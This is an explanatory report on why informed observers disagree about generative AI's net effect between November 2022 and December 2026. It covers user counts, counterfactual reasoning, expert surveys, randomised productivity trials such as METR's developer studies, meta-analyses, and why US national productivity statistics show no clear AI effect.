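# Why informed observers disagree about generative AI's net effect so far

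## What is being judged, and how far apart are the verdicts?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Its best-known form is the chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model is trained on an enormous body of writing to continue a text one fragment at a time, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. The term excludes many other systems that people call AI, such as the algorithms that rank social media posts or the software that flags suspicious shadows on X-rays, which sort and score things that already exist. The distinction matters because people who answer survey questions about "AI" often have these older systems in mind.

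In this report, "so far" means the four years from November 2022 to December 2026. The period begins with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 because earlier language models and image generators reached relatively few people. Hopes and fears about the technology's effects after December 2026 fall outside the question, even if they influence people's answers.

### How many people use it

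Nobody has taken a census of users, and the published counts differ by a factor of more than two. The most quoted count is OpenAI's own, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. In early December 2026, the company had about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paid subscriptions, including business plans. Weekly users were up from 700 million in a September 2025 OpenAI study and 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News.

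A computer system identifies these users, so they don't correspond exactly to people. According to a footnote in the 2025 study, cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), OpenAI's researchers counted logged-in users by login credentials and everyone else by browser cookies. A person with two accounts was therefore counted twice, as was a person who used a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents.

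Microsoft instead starts from anonymised usage data on its own platforms, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population (*Global AI adoption in 2025*). By this measure, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). That is about one billion people, out of a little over five billion of working age.

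EMARKETER's count is much higher than the other two. Its *Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026* (2026) puts the expected number of monthly generative AI users in 2026 at 2.39 billion. Part of the gap comes from how users are defined. According to the note to a companion chart, *Almost 2.4 Billion People Worldwide Will Use GenAI in 2026* (2026), EMARKETER includes Google's conversational search and Amazon's shopping assistant, so someone who asks Amazon's assistant about a product counts as a user. China may explain another part. EMARKETER expects 545.6 million users there, more than in any other country, while Microsoft's coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

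Any estimate of how many people AI has harmed or helped depends on which user count is chosen. If one user in a thousand comes to some harm, that is about one million people by Microsoft's count and 2.4 million by EMARKETER's. The figures are only precise enough to support "more than a billion" users.

Use also varies widely between countries. The same 凤凰网 article gives 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates, 33.0% for the United States, and averages of 28.8% for the richer countries of the "Global North" and 16.2% for the "Global South", with the gap widening. On Microsoft's measure, more than four in five working-age people did not use the technology in the spring of 2026, though it may still have affected them.

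### What "net effect" means

The net effect of generative AI is the sum, over all people and all the outcomes that matter to them, of the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the technology. In symbols:

N = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ (Yᵢₖ − Y⁰ᵢₖ)

Here Yᵢₖ is outcome k, such as income or nights of good sleep, as it turned out for person i between November 2022 and December 2026. Y⁰ᵢₖ is the same outcome for the same person in a world without generative AI. The weight wₖ puts income, sleep and all other outcomes on one scale, which is where values enter the sum. The weight is negative for outcomes where more is worse, such as days of illness.

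This definition sums effects across everyone, including the freelance translator who has never used a chatbot but whose clients have. It counts only the difference generative AI makes. A fraudulent email written with a chatbot counts only to the extent that the criminal would otherwise have written a worse one, or none. A chatbot's explanation of a tax form counts only to the extent that it improves on what the same person would have found with a search engine. Counting this way shrinks many of the claims that enthusiasts and critics make. A net effect near zero does not mean that little has happened, since large gains for some people can offset large losses for others.

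The difficulty is Y⁰, the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without generative AI. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it. A few statistical ideas describe how they do this and how they go wrong, and one invented example can illustrate most of them. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot tutor raises pupils' exam marks. For a pupil who used the tutor, the counterfactual is the mark the same pupil would have got without it. The researcher can't observe that mark because the pupil sat the exam only once, after using the tutor.

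In a *randomised trial*, the researcher lets chance decide which pupils get the tutor. If there are enough pupils, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, from talent to parents, so the marks of those without the tutor can stand in for what the others would have scored without it.

Often there is no such trial, and the researcher has to compare pupils who chose the tutor with pupils who did not. Suppose richer families are more likely both to pay for the tutor and to have a quiet room for homework. Family income is then a *confounder*, a third factor that is correlated with AI use and also affects the outcome, so an observer can mistake its effect for the effect of AI.

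A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the people, tasks or cases in a study differ from those left out. The tutor will look better than it is if only satisfied pupils answer the follow-up questionnaire, and worse if the researcher finds pupils through a forum for complaints. Adding more pupils from the same source does not correct the distortion.

Even a well-run trial leaves some doubt, because chance never balances the groups perfectly. Researchers express this uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the trial finds an average gain of four marks, with an interval from a loss of one mark to a gain of nine, the data fit anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. A newspaper could truthfully report that the study "found no significant effect", but a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the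 tutor does nothing.

The *base rate* is how common an outcome is in a population regardless of AI use. It matters more as the number of users grows. A misfortune that happens to one person in 10,000 in any given week will happen to about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, even if the chatbot plays no part in it. All of them will have a recent chat history, and some of those histories will make the chatbot look responsible.

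The trial also can't measure the net effect on its own. It compares pupils who have the tutor with pupils who don't, but both groups live in a world where the tutor exists. If the local university has a fixed number of places, a pupil who gains marks may take a place from another pupil. The trial records the gain, but to find the net effect a researcher would also have to subtract the other pupil's loss. That would require knowing how the whole town would have fared without the tutor.

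### How far apart the verdicts are

In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues asked members of the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of academics who study what makes people's lives go well, whether advances in AI since 2000 had, overall, improved human wellbeing (*Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, 2025). Of the 26 who replied, one completely agreed, three agreed, seventeen neither agreed nor disagreed, and five disagreed, none of them completely.

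Only Daniel Benjamin, an economist at the University of Southern California, completely agreed. Benjamin argued that AI has raised productivity, and that higher productivity generally raises output and with it human wellbeing. Paul Frijters of the London School of Economics disagreed. Wellbeing has declined since 2010, Frijters wrote, and AI came to fruition only after that, so a first guess is that it has not helped. Frijters argued that AI's civilian uses have mostly served consumer convenience, which does little for wellbeing, while its uses in war, marketing, surveillance and propaganda have left people less safe and less free. David Blanchflower of Dartmouth College chose the middle answer, citing "little evidence either way".

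All three work in economics, so the split does not come from a misunderstanding between disciplines. Benjamin's argument has two steps. The first, that AI raises productivity, is still disputed at the level of whole economies. Frijters rejects the second, at least for the kind of gain that AI had brought by then. But Frijters's own evidence is a trend over time, which may reflect other changes in the same years, such as the spread of smartphones and a pandemic. Frijters acknowledges this, calling the question one "on which we can only guess". Given the evidence Benjamin and Frijters cite, Blanchflower's answer is the easiest to defend.

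The seventeen in the middle do not share a view, though. Blanchflower, Martin Binder and Conal Smith chose the middle because they knew of no good evidence. Arthur Grimes thought the effect had been trivial because AI had not materially changed family ties, health, living standards or freedom. Anthony Lepinteur wrote that AI had saved lives through better health care but that its benefits had not reached everyone equally. John Helliwell also ticked "neither", although he saw signs, especially in the United States, that societal losses were overshadowing the scientific gains.

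The line between the middle and "disagree" is blurred as well. Martijn Hendriks thought that benefits and drawbacks roughly balanced, which is close to Grimes's estimate, but disagreed with the statement. Hendriks's answer was strictly the more logical one, since a net effect of zero is not an improvement. Chris Barrington-Leigh, who directs the panel, admitted to knowing too little to tally an overall effect but disagreed anyway, suspecting that the negatives may dominate if the answer is not obvious. The comments therefore convey more than the tally of answers, because people with similar beliefs ticked different boxes and beliefs varied considerably among those who ticked the same one.

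The survey's larger limitation here is that it asked about all AI since 2000, not generative AI alone. Barrington-Leigh and colleagues report that most respondents took the term to include machine learning far older than language models, and many of the harms respondents listed come from the ranking of posts on social media. Smith knew of no strong evidence about wellbeing if "AI" meant language models, but leaned towards pessimism if it included social-media algorithms, citing research on young people's mental health. The panel also answered little more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and its members specialise in wellbeing, not AI. They mostly declined to give a verdict on AI as a whole, and their replies cannot settle the question of generative AI's net effect.

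AI specialists are much more confident than the public, but mainly about the future. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. This 39-point gap is in expectations and has no direct bearing on the effect so far. Pew also asked about experience. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public had found it extremely or very helpful. That gap is smaller but still wide, and it concerns how much a chatbot helped the respondent, not how it affected anyone else. There is also a selection effect, because people who work in AI know more about it than most but were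 also drawn to the technology in the first place and now earn their living from it.

Outside the United States, the public mood is wary but not hostile. IT-Online reports a Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any country. Pew asked how people felt about a trend, so their answers mix present experience with fear of the future, and no one can separate the two.

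Most of the panellists could list benefits and harms at length, so ignorance explains little of this spread, at least among them. Four problems with the evidence make such disagreement possible. First, the effects are uneven, so an office worker who saves an hour a day and an illustrator who has lost commissions can both describe their own situation correctly and draw opposite conclusions about the overall effect. Second, AI's influence is hard to isolate because, as the panellist Mohsen Joshanloo put it, it is entangled with the broader technological, economic and social changes of the same years. Third, the indicators that could register an effect on a whole society, such as national accounts and mortality statistics, arrive late, and statisticians often revise them afterwards. Fourth, people use striking anecdotes in place of rates. Conversations with customer-service bots made Binder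 want to scream that AI does no good, but Binder added that this reaction only reflected a run of bad encounters.

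## Do controlled studies show that generative AI makes people more productive?

Benjamin's argument for a positive effect began with the claim that AI raises productivity. Researchers can test that claim directly for a single task by letting some people use AI, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' *labour productivity*, or output per hour of work. Hundreds of papers now report roughly this kind of comparison. Most show higher productivity with AI, by amounts that depend on the task, the worker and how the researchers measured output, but the best-known trial with experienced programmers showed lower productivity.

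### Support agents, writers and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) analysed data from 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. The staged introduction let the economists compare the change in output among agents who had just received the assistant with the change over the same months among those still waiting. The comparison cancels out lasting differences between agents and events that affected everyone at once, such as a faulty software update. It would be misleading if managers had given the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway, a risk that a randomised trial avoids.

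Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, according to Imas's running research review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A likely reason for the difference is that the assistant drew on patterns in past conversations, so it gave newcomers habits that the best agents already had. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the top fifth. This fits the explanation, but weaker agents might also follow bad advice more often, so these percentages alone can't show that the advice was good.

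Trials from 2023 had produced larger effects on narrower tasks. In Imas's summary, Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals short writing assignments, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished faster by 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread), and evaluators who did not know who had used it rated their texts 0.4 standard deviations higher. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time. Everyone in that trial did the same small exercise, and similar exercises probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

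Researchers later ran experiments in ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to Imas, developers who used the AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval). They also started 38% more builds (the step that turns code into a working program), but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Some of the extra activity may therefore have been trial and error.

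Imas also describes an experiment by Ju and Aral in which 2,310 people made 11,138 advertisements, working either with another person or with an AI. Teams of one person and an AI produced about 73% more ad text per worker than pairs of people, but the pairs made better images. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve. Access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Most of the gap came back in a follow-up exercise without AI, so AI improved people's answers much more than their skills.

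### Slower, and convinced of the opposite

A trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI made experienced programmers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and improve, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

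Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each job. Because the list was fixed before the coin flip, developers could not raise their score by splitting one job into three, as they could if the trial had counted finished pull requests. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers reported how long they spent on each job, including any corrections after a colleague's review.

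The researchers estimated the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, developers took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is about 16% fewer tasks per hour, the unit used in the customer-support study. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 19% estimate corrects for this using the developers' own forecasts of difficulty.

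Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine learning specialists predicted a 38% cut.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, which may help explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, perhaps because a person with five years on a project has knowledge that the model lacks. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time.

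METR considers the misjudgement a firmer finding than the slowdown. In an essay on how to communicate the result, it points out that the interval for the slowdown nearly includes zero but is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. Even if AI increased the time they took by only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, they were off by 22 percentage points. The slowdown estimate is based on 16 developers in one unusual setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimated what results repeated trials might give if AI's effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. The estimates ranged from 55% less time to 193% more, with a probability of between 66% and 79% that AI slows such developers down on average.

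It is less clear why the developers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. If so, AI had a benefit that the trial's timings didn't measure, because less tiring work has value even when it takes longer.

### The disappearing control group

In August 2025 METR started a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result. They probably had, but the trial could not show by how much. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the trial's data "an unreliable signal" of the current effect.

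The design was much the same, with 10 developers from the first trial, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated an 18% reduction in time with AI, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, and the intervals cover only chance variation, not the effect of which people and tasks were missing.

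By then many developers had started using AI agents, programs that carry out a long series of steps on their own, and an increasing share refused to do half their work without AI. One developer in the new trial avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Leaving out such jobs can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine jobs that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth job out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

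Other problems affected the estimate too, and some of them could push it in either direction.

| What went wrong | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI declined to take part | Too small |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, if it made those refusals more common |
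| Some developers left tasks unfinished when the draw ruled out AI; one finished none of them | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
| Developers worked on other things while agents ran, and struggled to log their time | Either way: too small if they logged the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent supervising |
| Some developers produced work of different quality with and without AI | Either way, depending on which version was better |

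METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. It adds that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. That seems right for the refusals, though the uncertain rows of the table leave some doubt. Subtracting one trial's estimate from the other's would not show that AI had improved by 37 points, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second trial. Bowley (2026) complains in *METR's developer productivity research* that the 18% has nevertheless circulated online as a finding.

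Programmers who turn down paid work because they would have to do it without AI clearly value the tool, which is some evidence that it helps them. But their preference can't replace a measurement, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. The refusals also make that measurement harder to get, because fewer and fewer programmers are willing to join the control group, which stands in for the world without AI.

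METR has proposed several ways around this problem. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Researchers could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back selected tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the results would be less precise for the same number of developers. METR also plans to use records of real work, questionnaires and tests of what agents can do alone.

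Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a version of this in which nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. Researchers randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 model or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this design measures how much better one model is than another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

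Questionnaires are cheaper, but they again rely on how fast people feel they are working. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, many of them programmers and researchers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so keen users may be over-represented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

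### What the pooled studies show

A *meta-analysis* combines many studies into one estimate. Because the studies measure output differently, researchers usually convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.33 means that the average person with AI did better than about 63% of those without it.

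Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, reached that figure for programming by combining 16 estimates from 14 studies, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. In laboratory experiments g was 0.73, compared with 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differed reliably from zero. Laboratory tasks tend to be short and self-contained, while in real projects programmers must fit new code into old code and coordinate with colleagues. A similar gap appears across occupations, though less clearly. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, put the average gain at 17% across 34 papers and found some evidence that experiments show larger gains than studies of real events without random assignment.

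If researchers or journals tend to shelve disappointing results, which is called *publication bias*, an average of published studies will be too high. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If the low ones are missing, small studies will appear to show larger effects than big ones. Maier and colleagues found clear lopsidedness of this kind. They then used a procedure called trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and adds substitutes for them. It added none, and they suggest that the lopsidedness may reflect real differences between settings.

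That explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same combination of results in a much larger collection and caution that trim-and-fill can't fully settle the question. Another reason to suspect that the average for programming is too high is that the studies Maier and colleagues rated as less prone to bias had a g of only 0.08 (interval −0.29 to 0.45), compared with 0.50 for the rest. This difference could be due to chance, but the less bias-prone studies alone would not establish any gain.

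*AutoAnalysis* covers 420 peer-reviewed papers on many kinds of task, from which AI agents extracted 1,955 estimates. People with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). The outcomes include accuracy and creative quality as well as speed, so this is not strictly an estimate of productivity. A smaller set of 171 estimates came with data on how the AI did alone. In that set, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = 0.35). People often do better with AI's help, but they also override its good answers or accept its bad ones.

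### What a task study leaves out

Working faster may not make people more productive if the quality of their work falls. Imas summarizes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When the tasks suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. On a task chosen to lie outside its abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it. Other drawbacks appear only later. Shen and Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 50% on a later quiz about the material, compared with 67% for those without it.

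Other people do much of the checking. METR's first trial included the time a developer spent on corrections after review but not the time the reviewer spent reading. Imas also points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If coding takes up 30% of the week and AI halves that time, the programmer saves 15% of the week, or less if reviewers now have a longer queue.

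The same limit can apply in scientific research. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested ideas pile up. Scientists can still benefit from having more ideas, because they can choose better ones to test, but research as a whole would not speed up as much as hypothesis generation.

AI also changes which tasks people attempt, and this makes "how much faster" an ambiguous question. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) works through an example. An engineer spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four changes to a program. AI then doubles the speed of the program changes, and the engineer, still dividing the day equally, makes eight of them. There are three ways to state the gain:

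- The old workload, four of each, used to take eight hours and now takes six, so the engineer is 33% faster.
- The new workload, four documents and eight changes, would have taken twelve hours and now takes eight, so the engineer is 50% faster.
- If the value of a day's work is √(documents × changes), it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The gain in value falls between the two speedups because the engineer has shifted towards work that AI made faster, some of which was not worth doing before. The gap between the speedups widens as AI improves. If program changes become five times as fast, the speedup is 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one, while value rises by 124%. In practice, people may also misjudge where AI helps them, and then the gain in value can fall outside this range.

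Records of output without a comparison group are especially easy to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (Kwa, 2026). Research output did not rise eightfold, because coding is only part of research. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there gets done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, faced the same difficulty when it estimated how long AI-assisted code would have taken to write by hand. It treats the result as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

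Finally, the models in these studies are old. According to lecture notes on the customer-support paper, also titled *Generative AI at work* (2025), the support workers' assistant ran on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first circulated their paper in April 2023, and it appeared in a journal two years later. METR likewise measured its slowdown with tools from early 2025, before most developers used AI agents. Maier and colleagues found no trend toward larger gains with newer models in studies published up to 2025. METR's second trial was meant to test whether AI agents have since changed that.

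### From tasks to firms

People usually produce more per hour with AI on well-defined work that suits the model, and beginners often gain the most. The evidence is strong for customer support and short writing tasks, but weaker for experienced programmers in large projects, where the only reliable measurement is out of date and the newer one is not reliable.

Companies care about revenue and costs, but few experiments have measured either. Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random group of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser for five months, while the others got a standard business guide. According to Imas, the adviser had no reliable average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those that had been doing badly declined by 8–10%. This is the opposite of the customer-support result. A beginner in customer support can use a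 suggested reply as it stands, but a business owner has to judge which advice to follow.

METR also assessed a whole company, Anthropic, from the inside. It estimated after 11 weeks that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the assessment had no comparable company working without AI as a control. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Results from a company that builds AI are also a poor guide to AI's effect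 on other kinds of companies, such as insurers.

Adding up firms' gains would still not give the gain to an economy. Imas cites field experiments by Fang, Yuan and colleagues in which customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%. Some of those customers may have bought less from competitors, whose losses would have to be subtracted. Time savings raise national output only if workers or their employers use the time saved to do more work, and firms must first pay for software, training and reorganisation, which task trials don't measure. *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship*, an OECD review of experiments, lists the long-term effects on businesses among the gaps in the research. Randomised trials of whole firms could fill part of that gap, but they would not measure the effects on those firms' rivals, so economists also look for AI's effect in national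 statistics.

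## Why is there no clear AI effect in national productivity figures?

Output per hour in the United States is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It rose about 1.2% in that quarter alone, an annualised rate of 4.9%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

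Economists disagree about how much of this speed-up comes from AI. The US national accounts have no line for AI, as *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* points out, so researchers have to estimate how fast productivity would have grown without it.

Researchers have to separate the effects of using AI from the effects of building it. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment is spent on imports. That figure excludes any productivity gains among people who use AI. Furman believes those gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

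### How big should the effect be?

The gains in task studies apply only to the work that people do with AI. A rough rule converts them into a gain for the whole economy:

economy-wide gain ≈ share of all work affected × average gain on that work

If AI makes a tenth of all work 20% more productive, the economy gains about 2%.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a version of this rule in 2024 to argue that AI's effect would be modest. He started from an estimate that AI could do or speed up about 20% of work tasks, and assumed that firms would find this worthwhile for 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, the average from early studies of writers and customer-support agents. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Yotzov, Barrero and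 colleagues (2026) cite this in *Firm Data on AI* as Acemoglu's upper limit for the ten-year rise in *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs.

People have taken up AI faster than Acemoglu's inputs implied. Alexander Bick and colleagues estimate that generative AI was used in 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. This share is only loosely comparable with Acemoglu's, because it measures hours in which people use AI rather than tasks that AI has made cheaper. Still, substituting Bick's share for Acemoglu's in the same rule gives a larger gain in under three years than Acemoglu expected in ten.

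| Share of work affected | Gain on that work | Economy-wide gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of tasks (Acemoglu, over ten years) | 14.4% off total cost | 0.66% in total factor productivity |
| 5.7% of hours (Bick, by mid-2025) | 14.4% off total cost | 0.8% in total factor productivity |
| 5.7% of hours | 15%, as in the customer-support study | 0.9% in labour productivity |
| 5.7% of hours | 27%, Acemoglu's labour saving | 1.5% in labour productivity |

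An earlier estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which Fortune (2026) gives as 1.1%, lies between the last two rows. Spread over the period from ChatGPT's release to mid-2025, the estimates in those rows imply 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. That much extra growth would make a country much richer over decades, but it is hard to see over three years because many other things move productivity growth by as much or more.

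The true figure could fall below this range if people overestimate what AI does for them, or if the time they save does not turn into extra output. It could be above the range if AI also leads to new products and faster research, since the rule covers only existing work. Usage has probably also grown since mid-2025, which would raise the figure. The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Aghion and Bunel used a similar framework and forecast anything from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

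### Other explanations for the speed-up

The timing of the recent rise in US productivity growth suggests that something other than AI started it. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group think tank, Syverson (2026) puts labour productivity growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% since mid-2022. ChatGPT did not exist in mid-2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. But Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved people into more productive work.

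Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026.

This argument gives good reason to doubt that AI started the speed-up, but much less reason to doubt that it contributed later. Suppose the burst of job changes added 0.7 points to growth in 2023 and then faded, while AI's contribution rose from nothing to 0.5 points. Total growth would have stayed fairly steady even though its causes had changed. Syverson allows for this possibility and considers AI a more plausible driver the longer the speed-up lasts.

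Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a different explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. From 2022 they reduced this surplus. Output per hour rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer hours, even if its technology has not changed.

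Luck points out that output growth barely changed between 2013–2019 and the years to 2025, while growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. But in the computer boom of the late 1990s, output growth sped up. Luck also finds that growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers.

That is good evidence that hoarding affected hours, but a company can shed its surplus staff from 2021 only once. In the third quarter of 2026, hours worked were 0.2% higher than a year earlier and output was 2.6% higher, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Shedding those staff is a less convincing explanation for productivity growth in that year than in 2023.

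Luck's other main evidence is total factor productivity. Workers can produce more per hour simply because they have more equipment, and economists separate this from greater efficiency with a standard equation:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour

Here α is capital's share of income, often around 0.3. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of using existing workers and machines more intensively. Luck notes that this adjusted measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5%. Taken at face value, the adjusted figure means that the American economy gained almost no efficiency that year, from AI or anything else.

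However, economists calculate total factor productivity as a residual, by subtracting everything else they can measure, so any error in output, hours or capital ends up in it. Abdelrahman and Foerster of the San Francisco Fed are also less pessimistic than Luck about the bank's own series. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), they used a statistical model that divides the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. With data to the end of 2025, they estimated a 57% probability that the economy was in a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

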